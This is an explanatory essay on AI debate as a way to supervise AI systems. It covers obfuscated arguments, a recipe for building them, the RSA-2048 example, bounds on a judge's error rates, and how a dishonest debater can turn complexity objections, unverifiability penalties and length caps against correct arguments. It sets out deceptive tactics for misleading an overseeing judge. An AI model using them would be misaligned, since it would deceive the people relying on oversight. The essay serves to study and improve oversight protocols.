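# Dishonest use of anti-obfuscation rules against true complex arguments in AI debate

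## What is AI debate, and what is an obfuscated argument?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a less capable judge, which can be a person or another model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. If honest arguing wins more often than dishonest arguing, this training should produce systems that give correct answers, including answers the judge could not have worked out alone.

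Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from two existing ways of training machines. A person can demonstrate a task or, if nobody can perform it, judge the machine's attempts. Both methods break down once an answer may contain a mistake too subtle for the person to see. A second machine could point out the mistake, but it might be wrong, so the first machine needs a chance to reply, and that reply may need a reply. In a debate, the machines continue this exchange until the person judging can decide. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

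The judge has little to check because the debaters go straight to the point where they disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a code library that the function calls. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of that library. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without reading the program.

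### From a claim to a step the judge can check

In a decomposition, a debater breaks a claim into subclaims that together should settle it. Repeated splitting produces an argument tree, with the original claim at the top and the claims that nobody splits further, called leaves, at the bottom. In a recursive debate, the two sides follow a single path down this tree, and whoever wins at the end of the path wins the debate.

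*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a toy example about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. The dishonest debater supports the claim by saying that five of the nine are at most 10 and the other four are above 10. The count above 10 is correct (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater disputes the other count, saying that there are only four primes up to 10. The dishonest debater then claims that two of the five lie between 5 and 10. The honest debater asks what "between" means, so that its meaning cannot change later, and is told "greater than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, sees that only 7 is prime, and rejects both the claim of two primes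 and the claim of nine that depended on it.

The procedure for counting primes up to 20 also works on ranges too large for anyone to search. Irving and colleagues describe it for all numbers of up to *n* binary digits. There are 2ⁿ numbers to examine, but each round halves the disputed range, so after about *n* rounds the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. They also proved a more general result about a judge whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Checking answers alone, this judge can handle the class of problems called NP, roughly those whose answers come with a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

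Perfect play is hard for the honest debater, who must know in every round which part of the opposing argument is wrong. The 2018 proof makes this possible by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. The only experiment in the same paper did not test this ability, because both debaters could see the whole image of a handwritten digit, so the honest debater always had access to the truth. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand.

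### The human experiments and the recipe

Language models in 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate, so Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had experts play the debaters and laypeople play the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One expert defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

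At first the dishonest side won by ordinary means: dodging questions, steering attention elsewhere, and using "the iceberg" to mean the ice in one sentence and the ice plus its air bubble in the next. The team countered the dodging with a fixed recursive format. Against shifting meanings they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater puts questions to a copy of the opponent saved from an earlier point in the debate. (With human debaters they had to approximate the copy.)

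Another problem was harder to fix this way. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. It argued that the pressure differs between the pipes and that higher pressure pushes water farther, so one jet must reach farther than the other. The honest side had good reason to think this argument was wrong but could not identify the flaw. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

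In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like the one about the pipes for every physics question they had been studying. They called these obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false and both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can locate it.

They also gave a recipe for building an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater starts with the answer it has to defend and finds a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that the answer would follow from it. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends each assertion in the same way.

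The dishonest debater's strategy depends on the subclaim having a 50% chance of being true. If it were plainly false, the honest debater would attack it, and if it were plainly true, they would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer, because the mistake would have to be there. At 50%, the honest debater can only guess which to attack, and must guess again in the next round. After enough rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false claims that the honest debater didn't challenge, from which the false answer follows easily.

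In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had built a number of such arguments and judged them by eye, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works. The team also did not systematically show the arguments to outside experts to see whether they could find the flaws. We can therefore conclude little from the human debates except that the problem arose in practice, among capable people, without anyone setting out to construct a puzzle. It is easier to show that the trick can work in principle.

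### One error, four places to hide it

Barnes and Christiano do so with a small piece of formal logic. Suppose that *F* is false and that the dishonest debater must argue for it. Write *A* ⇒ *F* for "if *A*, then *F*", a statement that is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The dishonest debater picks some *A* that both sides think 50% likely and makes two claims:

- (1) *A*
- (2) *A* ⇒ *F*

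If both held, *F* would follow. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them fails, and which one depends on whether *A* is true, which neither debater knows. To defend (1), the dishonest debater picks an unrelated *B*, also 50% likely, and splits again:

- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

To defend (2), the dishonest debater does the same with a third statement, *C*:

- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
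- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

The argument now has four leaves. If *A* is true, then (1.1) and (1.2) both hold, because each ends in *A*, so the error must be under (2). In this case *A* ⇒ *F* is false, so (2.1) fails if *C* is true and (2.2) fails if *C* is false. If *A* is false, the same reasoning puts the error under (1), and which leaf fails depends on *B*.

| If this is the case | the only false leaf is | Probability |
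|---|---|---|
| *A* true, *C* true | (2.1) | 1/4 |
| *A* true, *C* false | (2.2) | 1/4 |
| *A* false, *B* true | (1.1) | 1/4 |
| *A* false, *B* false | (1.2) | 1/4 |

Both debaters are certain that the argument contains an error, but each leaf, taken alone, is 75% likely to be true. If the argument is split further, to ten levels, only one of its 1,024 leaves is false, so an honest debater who has to guess the path will find it in about one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the judge reaches a correct leaf. The example is simplified, since it covers only where the error is and not how a judge would settle a leaf like *B* ⇒ *A*.

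### RSA-2048

In a second illustration from Barnes and Christiano, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published.

The honest debater says yes and runs a primality test. Such tests can show that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) without revealing those smaller numbers. In their retelling of the example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller-Rabin test, which checks whether the number has a property that every prime has. The honest debater also gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that any number that fails the test is composite.

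The dishonest debater says no, then picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The debater chooses *X* so that the two claims look about equally likely. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of them is false. But reliably identifying which one, in this round and every later round as the ranges shrink, would amount to factoring the number, because each correct answer narrows the search and about a thousand of them would pin down the smaller factor. No known method can factor a number this large in a reasonable time. So the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest debater splits it again, and the debate almost certainly ends on a small range that contains no factor.

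The number remains unfactored after a year of advances in code-breaking. In September, Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher had factored a smaller number of the same family, but that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for non-quantum computers. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

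The dishonest debater can also make the same claim as the honest debater, saying that the proof behind the honest debater's test must contain a mistake but that they cannot identify the step. This reply is weak because the proof is fairly short, so a mistake in it would be far easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The honest debater might well be able to explain this difference to the judge, so Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. They worried more about the physics arguments, which had no such recognizable structure.

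They gave up the hope behind the PSPACE result. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only when searching it at random would turn up any flaw. That holds if the argument is small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, debate drops from PSPACE to a class called MA, roughly the problems for which a debater can write out the whole proof and the judge can check it using some random choices.

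### Where the problem stands, and the two ways to fail

The problem dates from 2020 in this form, and researchers have since solved parts of it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace this progress through three protocols in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The first, from 2024, works for a more limited class of problems. In the second, the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. The third is their own, from October 2026. The last two cover arguments that survive small errors in their subclaims, but the difficulty remains for other arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls it an area of active research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main known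 way debate can fail.

Any repair has to avoid both false acceptance, which is accepting a false claim, and false rejection, which is rejecting a true one. A clerk who approves travel expenses makes the first error by paying a forged claim and the second by refusing a genuine one. The clerk could rule out false acceptance by refusing every claim, or false rejection by paying every claim, but neither policy would be of much use to a company.

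Two properties of a debate protocol, the set of rules for arguing and judging, correspond to these errors. A protocol is sound if false claims lose, and complete if true claims of the kind it covers can win. Li and colleagues state both as guarantees that hold whatever the other side tries. A debater with a correct claim can win by arguing honestly, and an honest opponent of an incorrect claim wins with overwhelming probability.

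An obfuscated argument that wins is a failure of soundness. The natural response is to make the judge warier of long arguments, but this reduces completeness, because the judge may then reject true claims that need long arguments. Similarly, a clerk who refuses any expense claim with more than twenty receipts will stop a forger who hides one fake among two hundred, but will also refuse an honest salesman's claim after a month of travel. Irving and colleagues raised a related concern in 2018. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits, with justification, that a question is too hard to settle, but they warned that debate becomes useless if the best move is always to say that nobody can know.

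Proposals for making the judge warier come in three forms. A complexity objection lets a debater claim that the opposing argument is too complex to trust, without naming a wrong step. An unverifiability penalty takes points from a debater for each claim the judge cannot verify. A length cap limits the number of words, steps or rounds a debater may use. A dishonest debater can use any of these against a long and correct argument.

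## Why can the judge not tell a true complex argument from an obfuscated one?

A rule against obfuscated arguments would do little harm if the judge could apply it only to obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would let a judge distinguish them, but could not find one. They illustrate the difficulty with two debates, one over a false conclusion and one over a true one, that look almost the same to the judge.

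The argument in the first debate is obfuscated. It is so large that a simple search would probably miss its few wrong steps, and the honest debater attacking it can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In the second debate, both debaters know that the conclusion is true. This argument is also too large to search for errors. It is conjunctive, which means that the conclusion depends on all or nearly all of the steps being right, so a few errors would make the argument fail. The argument contains no errors, but the dishonest debater claims that it has enough to fail and professes not to know where the errors are.

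The judge hears the same exchange whether the complex argument is true or obfuscated. One debater defends the argument and says that an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust it. The other says that there is probably an error somewhere but cannot name a wrong step. The judge can examine a step, but this hardly helps, because all the steps of the true argument are correct and so are almost all the steps of the false one. This leads to the symmetry objection, which is that a rule that makes the judge reject the false argument because of how it looks will also make the judge reject the true one.

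Normally the debaters' knowledge solves this problem for the judge. Barnes explained to Filan that when two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, a lay judge can only guess which claim to look into, but the physicists know which mistake is real. The team's rules therefore let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. Against an obfuscated argument, though, the honest debater also loses points and almost always finds nothing, since, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they can do no better than guess at random.

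*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, describes the same trouble in a formal model. The AI debaters in the model know the answers to some questions that the human judge does not, and they answer "I don't know" to the rest. A dishonest debater can build an argument entirely from questions that neither debater can answer, and fill in a yes or a no for each. In the worst case, exactly one of these answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. The opponent then has to check every step, so the debaters lose the time they hoped to save by following a single path.

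### A bound on the judge's two error rates

Suppose a judge sees two arguments of 1,000 steps each. The true one has no wrong step, while the false one has a single wrong step, equally likely to be anywhere, and otherwise looks the same. (The logic example from 2020, split to ten levels, is about this size, with one false leaf among 1,024.) If the judge has time to check only 20 steps, picked at random, it has at most a 2% chance of checking the wrong step, so it will usually be unable to tell the two arguments apart.

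If a false argument has one wrong step among 1,000 and the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance that the wrong step is among them is 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the judge finds all 20 steps correct, as always happens with the true argument.

Now let *q* be the probability that the judge accepts an argument after finding 20 correct steps. Whatever rule the judge follows, strict or lenient, *q* must be the same for both arguments, because the judge has seen the same thing in each.

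- The true argument always yields 20 correct steps, so the judge wrongly rejects it with probability 1 − *q*.
- The false argument yields 20 correct steps 98% of the time, and the judge then accepts it with probability *q*. In the remaining 2% the judge finds the error and rejects it. So the judge wrongly accepts it with probability 0.98*q*.

Adding the two gives

false rejection + false acceptance = (1 − *q*) + 0.98*q* = 1 − 0.02*q*.

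Since *q* is at most 1, the sum is at least 0.98. A judge who sometimes accepted an argument after finding the error would do worse.

The most lenient rule, accepting whenever no error turns up, never rejects the true argument and accepts the false one 98% of the time, so its two error rates add up to exactly 98%. A judge who tosses a coin after 20 correct steps rejects the true argument 50% of the time and accepts the false one 49% of the time. To reduce false acceptance to 5%, *q*, the chance that the judge accepts after 20 correct steps, can be no higher than about 5.1%, and the judge then rejects the true argument about 95% of the time. Under these conditions, making the judge stricter raises false rejection by slightly more than it lowers false acceptance.

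A judge who rejects every argument of this kind never accepts a false one. Barnes pointed this out in 2025, in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and Irving. This is why Barnes had always thought of the problem as one of completeness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol in that post rejects both true and false arguments when small errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion, because it cannot tell them apart.

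The same algebra works for any number of steps. If the judge checks *k* steps out of *N*, the chance of finding the single error is *k*/*N*, and

false rejection + false acceptance ≥ 1 − *k*/*N*.

For an argument of 1,000 steps, this gives:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the error | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% |
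| 900 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The bound falls by the same amount with each step checked, so the judge has to check 900 of the 1,000 steps to bring it down to 10%. At that point, as Barnes and Christiano observed, there is little reason to hold an elaborate debate. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them line by line. One reader of their post suggested something similar, in which each debater writes a full argument in advance and the opponent quotes from it. This works only for arguments short enough to write down.

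If neither the judge nor the debaters have any idea where the error is, choosing the steps cleverly does not help, because any set of 20 steps is as good as another. Li and colleagues proved a general bound that covers judges who choose each check based on earlier results and have an honest debater's help. The bound assumes that the judge can learn about a step only by asking for a human verdict on it.

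The 98% figure assumes that a single wrong step can make the conclusion false. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, twenty random checks would miss all of the errors at most about 35% of the time. If at least 200 steps had to be wrong, they would miss all of them at most about 1% of the time. A long argument is therefore hard to check at random when one wrong step can overturn it, but length alone does not make it so.

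### Features that honest arguments share

The calculation assumed that the two arguments look alike apart from the error. If obfuscated arguments had some recognizable feature, the judge could use it to reject them without also rejecting the true ones. Barnes and Christiano considered two possible features.

One proposed test, whether an argument reflects how the debater came to hold the belief, does not reliably separate obfuscated arguments from honest ones, because the arguments that honest experts give to laypeople often fail it too. An expert may reach an answer through a trick or an instinct for which simplifications are safe, and a judge without that background has no reason to accept the shortcut. The expert then has to justify the instinct or build a longer argument without it, and the longer argument is not how the expert reached the answer. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts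 are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check at every step and that makes the layperson equally confident.

The judge also can't identify an obfuscated argument by its shape, because many true claims need arguments that are just as long, complicated and conjunctive. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls a question "unfair" if one side needs more complex arguments than the other. In its example, an honest debater has to reveal all *K* relevant features of the world to prove that the answer is yes. Similarly, a debater can disprove the claim that a program has no security holes by finding one, but proving the claim requires accounting for every part of the program, and a mistake about any part could ruin the case.

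Barnes and Christiano drew up argument trees for the physics problems. The dishonest trees covered an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees without checking every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

Barnes and Christiano drew two honest trees for comparison, and these were not much better. One already had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters also barely disagreed at the leaves. The widest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

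Small gaps like these compound over a long argument. Suppose a conclusion needs 30 steps, all of them correct, and errors in the steps are independent. If the judge is 99% confident of each step, their confidence in the conclusion should be 74%, but at 96% per step it falls to 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore push the judge's confidence in a true conclusion below 50% without strongly disputing any step. To resist this, the judge would have to tell 96% from 99% on points of physics they have just learned. With 60 steps, which is closer to the size of the full tree, even 99% confidence per step gives only 55% for the conclusion.

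The other honest tree, for a problem about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had been sent to one particular node. The debater would have needed to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. At that node, the judge would have seen an honest debater defending a poor step, even though the argument's conclusion was true.

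The two unfinished trees show that length and conjunctive structure are unreliable marks of dishonesty, since honest arguments can have both. They are not enough to estimate how often an honest debater has to rely on such an argument. In the 2025 comments, Barnes wrote that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built sturdier arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also found it plausible that, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized, the 2020 recipe for obfuscated arguments does not work for every claim. Irving, replying to Barnes, thought that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

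True complex arguments and obfuscated ones sometimes look different, as in the RSA-2048 example. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to refuse arguments like the dishonest one in that example, but they doubted this would work in practical cases. They noted that even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

### When the symmetry fails

The bound holds as long as the judge sees the same things in both debates, except in the rare case where a check hits an error. This condition can fail in two ways.

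The judge may have other evidence about the conclusion. Suppose a separate experiment supports 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. A judge who accepts an argument only if the experiment supports its conclusion and 20 random checks find no error will reject 20% of the true arguments and accept 19.6% of the false ones. These error rates add up to 39.6%, compared with 98% for the checks alone. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the experiment, since the sum would be 40% if the judge used only the experiment.

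In the debate about the two water pipes, the honest side could appeal to the impossibility of perpetual motion. That would help a judge who could follow and trust the point, but any other judge would then have two arguments to worry about.

The honest debater's other option is to show that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. In Barnes and Christiano's description of the hard pair, the two debates are hard to tell apart only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent should have been able to produce a flaw. They gave three reasons the honest debater might fail to do this. The opponent may not have been able to find a flaw even if one existed. The opponent may have been able to, but the honest debater does not know it. Or the honest debater may know it, but for a reason that does not come across in a debate, such as an intuition built up from many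 examples.

If the honest debater can convince the judge that an opponent would probably find any error, the opponent's failure to name a wrong step becomes evidence that the argument is true. Suppose the judge knows that an opponent would find the error in 90% of flawed arguments. By accepting every argument in which the opponent points to no real error, the judge will accept only 10% of the flawed ones and reject none of the true ones. This is why the short primality proof in the RSA-2048 example is in a stronger position than the claims about factors. Barnes explained in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving that, apart from the difference in size, the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would know which part of the proof to attack. They have no such concepts for the factors. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could tell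 these two cases apart, because it would let a judge trust some arguments that are both large and easy to overturn.

A reader of the 2020 post proposed a more direct remedy. An honest debater who can see that an argument was built to hide its flaw could start a new debate about whether it was built that way. The reader was unsure about the idea, partly because they did not know enough physics to see why the dishonest arguments were so hard to fault. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to justify to a judge. An obfuscated argument may well look odd to an expert, but the dishonest debater only has to keep it from looking odd to the judge, or keep the expert from explaining what is odd about it.

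Barnes gave the example of an expert who has worked through many physics problems and feels that one approach to a new problem will get messy while another will be cleaner. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described having this reaction to arguments in mechanics. Reasoning about energy is usually simpler there than reasoning about forces, so an unnecessarily roundabout argument looks a bit fishy. Barnes would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, and a lay judge starts out in the same position.

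The expert could defend the feeling by pointing to its track record, but the opponent can claim to have tried many problems too and found that using forces worked better. To settle this by debate, an AI debater would have to report how well each approach had done on each half of its training examples, then break those claims down further when challenged. Barnes did not expect a debater to remember any of this, since a reasonably efficient system keeps a habit without storing the record of how it formed. The debate about whether the argument is suspicious would then rest on another large set of claims in which neither debater could find the error.

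## How can rules against complexity be used against a correct argument?

Suppose an honest debater shows, in 1,000 correct steps, that a program has no security holes, and a dishonest debater has to persuade the judge that it has one. The dishonest debater has no real hole to point to, but a rule against complexity may let them win by complaining that the proof is too complicated, that it contains too many claims the judge cannot verify, or that it leaves things out.

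### The complexity objection

The complexity objection is meant for an honest debater who cannot find the wrong step in an obfuscated argument. If the judge cannot refute the objection, the argument fails.

A dishonest debater can raise the same objection to the correct proof, and the judge cannot refute it there either, since 20 correct steps out of 1,000 leave plenty of room for an error. As an illustration, suppose that objecting is free and always succeeds, and that a debater who searches for the wrong step instead can check only 20 steps. The opponent's chances of winning are then:

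| What the opponent does | If the long argument is true | If the long argument is obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a wrong step | 0% | 2% |
| Objects that the argument is too complex | 100% | 100% |

Objecting is the better move in both columns, so a debater facing a long argument has reason to object whatever they believe about it. The judge therefore learns nothing from the objection about whether the argument is true. Debaters will also learn not to make long arguments, and the side that can be brief will win any question whose correct answer needs one.

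This can happen even if the judge rejects most complexity objections. Barnes and colleagues noticed that, under their 2019 rules, a debater with a 10% chance of winning had an incentive to make any objection that was more than 10% likely to succeed. A dishonest debater facing a correct proof has almost no chance of winning otherwise, so they have reason to object even if the judge upholds only one complexity objection in twenty.

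A milder form of the objection appears in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a model both to write solutions to mathematics problems, as the solver, and to attack them, as the critic. A weaker model judges whether the solver's final answer is correct. Under one version of its instructions, a critic that finds no error must not suggest that the solution is correct, since mistakes are hard to isolate and it may have missed one. Instead, it should tell the judge which part of the solution to look at most carefully.

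This advice is sensible when a critic faces an obfuscated solution, but critics will also follow it when the solution is correct. The harm is limited because the judge still has to decide whether the answer is right.

### The unverifiability penalty

An unverifiability penalty is meant to stop debaters from relying on claims the judge can't check. Suppose both debaters start with the same score and lose one point for each such claim, and the higher score wins. A true argument with 25 such claims then loses to a short false one with two.

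If the judge penalizes the share of unverified claims instead of the number, the dishonest debater can lower that share by adding true claims that are easy to check. For example, if 25 of the true argument's 100 claims are unverified, its share is 25%, while a false argument made up of two unverified claims has a share of 100%. Adding 18 true, easily checked claims to the false argument lowers its share to 10%.

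The opponent may also have some control over which claims count as verified. To save the judge work, Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat a claim as true if both debaters agreed on it. If a rule like this is combined with a penalty for unverified claims, the opponent can make a claim count as unverified just by disputing it. Suppose a true argument has 40 claims, the judge can check 15 of them alone, and the argument loses a point for each unverified claim. If an honest opponent accepts 20 of the other 25, the argument loses 5 points, but if a dishonest opponent disputes all 25, it loses 25. In a debate that follows a single path, the judge will look into at most one of these disputes, so the opponent can raise the other 24 without consequence.

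One defence is to let the debater answer each dispute. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed this, along with having debaters quote from each other's written arguments. If one debater called a quoted passage unsupported, the other would have to produce the sentences that support it. A claim would then count as unverified only if its author had no answer. But when an argument is too long to write out, the opponent can dispute the supporting sentences too.

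Kenton and colleagues used a strict rule of this kind in their instructions to the judge. In the version without a critic, a solution may rely on standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. The judge must mark a solution incorrect if it cites a more advanced result without a complete proof. The judge decides what counts as advanced. The stated reason for caution is that the solver might cite results that do not exist.

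This rule catches invented theorems, but it also fails a solution that reaches the right answer using a real theorem from a graduate course. The solver can avoid this by proving the theorem in full, but this makes the solution longer and gives a critic more steps to attack. The harm is probably small for the problems in this study, which resemble high-school competition problems and seldom need advanced theorems. It would be much larger in research mathematics, where most proofs cite other papers.

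### The length cap

A length cap keeps a debater from burying an error in more text than the judge can read, but it can also hurt a correct argument. For example, if the cap is 150 words and a true argument has ten steps that each take 40 words to explain, the honest debater can either explain three steps properly and leave out seven, or give each step 15 words. Either way, the opponent can say that parts of the argument are unsupported, which is true of what the judge has read even though the full argument has no gaps.

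The cap can also protect false claims. With the same 150 words, a dishonest debater can make ten false claims of 15 words each. If each takes 40 words to refute, the honest debater can answer only three.

Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in their physics debates, which limited an argument to 250 characters and a debater's objections to it to the same length. In one debate, the dishonest side claimed that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This trick relies on two meanings of "the iceberg" and takes about 130 characters. The reply that Barnes and colleagues drafted to expose it takes about 220, nearly the whole allowance. They found that such replies did not work reliably.

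Making ambiguous debaters lose did not solve the problem, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will inevitably be ambiguous too. The symmetry objection therefore applied to ambiguity as well as complexity. Cross-examination helped with ambiguity because it happened outside the main debate, so it didn't take up the judge's attention, and the honest debater could then quote a single revealing answer.

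The effect of a cap also depends on whose words it limits. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques and rebuttals at 50, 100 or 150 words but left the solution uncapped. They added the cap because, in early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A cap on the critic protects correct solutions from being defeated by long critiques, but it also protects wrong ones. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may keep the critic from making substantive criticisms, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. The critic's private reasoning has no length limit, so it may well find a flaw that it has no room to explain.

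In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues also limited the solver to numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, to make the judge's work easier. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than without this format and then fell faster. They suspect that the model put effort into formatting that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics. The experiment shows only that such a limit can reduce accuracy even when there is no opponent to exploit the gaps it leaves.

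Debaters also adapt to length caps. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, describes American policy debate, where many speakers respond to time limits by reading at about 300 words a minute. An eight-minute speech at that speed holds 2,400 words, and the other team has to answer all of it. The post raises the possibility that AI debaters with a limited budget of text would develop a compressed language, which would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to help the judge.

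### Charging for an objection

The most obvious fix is to charge debaters for objections. The 2020 protocol had a charge of this kind, a small "recursion payment" for choosing where the debate went next. If only one debater was willing to pay at the end of a round, that debater chose. If both were, the rules picked one of them at random, and if neither was, the debate ended. Barnes and Christiano introduced the payments to stop a dishonest debater from asking the same question again and again to keep the debate from reaching a claim the judge could understand.

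A penalty for raising a complexity objection doesn't help much if the objection still wins the debate outright. If a win is worth 1 point and the penalty is 0.05, a successful objector gains 0.95 points, whether the argument is true or obfuscated. A penalty of more than 1 point would deter honest objectors as well as dishonest ones.

Making debaters give up points works better when they get a closer look at the argument in exchange, because a debater who attacks a correct argument then loses points and finds nothing. But this discourages attacks on obfuscated arguments just as much. Suppose a debater must give up 0.01 points to explore each level of a ten-level argument. If one of its 1,024 leaves is false, an honest debater who has to guess the path gives up 0.10 points for an expected gain of about 0.001. The judge will then accept both true and obfuscated arguments if, as under the team's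 rules, an argument stands whenever nobody exposes a flaw in it.

Recursion payments are more useful against specific false objections than against vague ones. In a comment on the May 2026 post, Ethan Elasky, who works on debate for AI safety, suggested them for cases where a critic saves an argument for the last turn, when nobody can answer it. If the critic says something badly wrong at the end, the other debater can pay for one more round and explain why. This helps when the critic has said that step 14 is wrong, because the other debater can defend step 14, but it helps much less when the critic has only said that there must be an error somewhere.

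### Fining spurious objections

A fine would fall only on objections that the judge considers spurious, so it seems fairer than a charge on every objection. Whether it works depends on how well the judge can recognize them. Suppose that a successful objection earns 1 point and that the judge fines the objector for every objection they reject. An objector whose objections the judge rejects with probability *d*, and who then pays a fine of *F*, can expect to score

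(1 − *d*) − *dF*.

A debater who doesn't object scores 0, so objecting is worthwhile whenever this number is positive. The table compares a judge who can recognize spurious objections fairly well with one who can't. The rates are illustrative.

| Judge | Fine | Dishonest objector's expected score | Honest objector's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 60% of spurious objections and 10% of justified ones | 2 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
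| Rejects 30% of both | 2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Rejects 30% of both | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With the first judge, any fine between about 0.7 and 9 points deters dishonest objectors without deterring honest ones, but no fine can do this with the second. A judge who hears nearly the same exchange whether the argument is true or obfuscated will be close to the second.

Another version would penalize the objector only if the other debater could show that the objection was spurious. This also works for an objection to a particular step. But to show that a complexity objection is spurious, the debater would have to show that the argument has no error anywhere, which the judge had no time to check.

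Barnes and colleagues' writeup gives a small example of how hard it is to design a fair challenge. Human debaters cannot be copied for cross-examination, so the team considered using pairs. A debater who suspected the opponent of changing a definition midway could issue a challenge. The opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would then answer the same question as the opponent. If the challenger's partner could tell which answer came from the opponent's partner, the challenger would win the whole debate.

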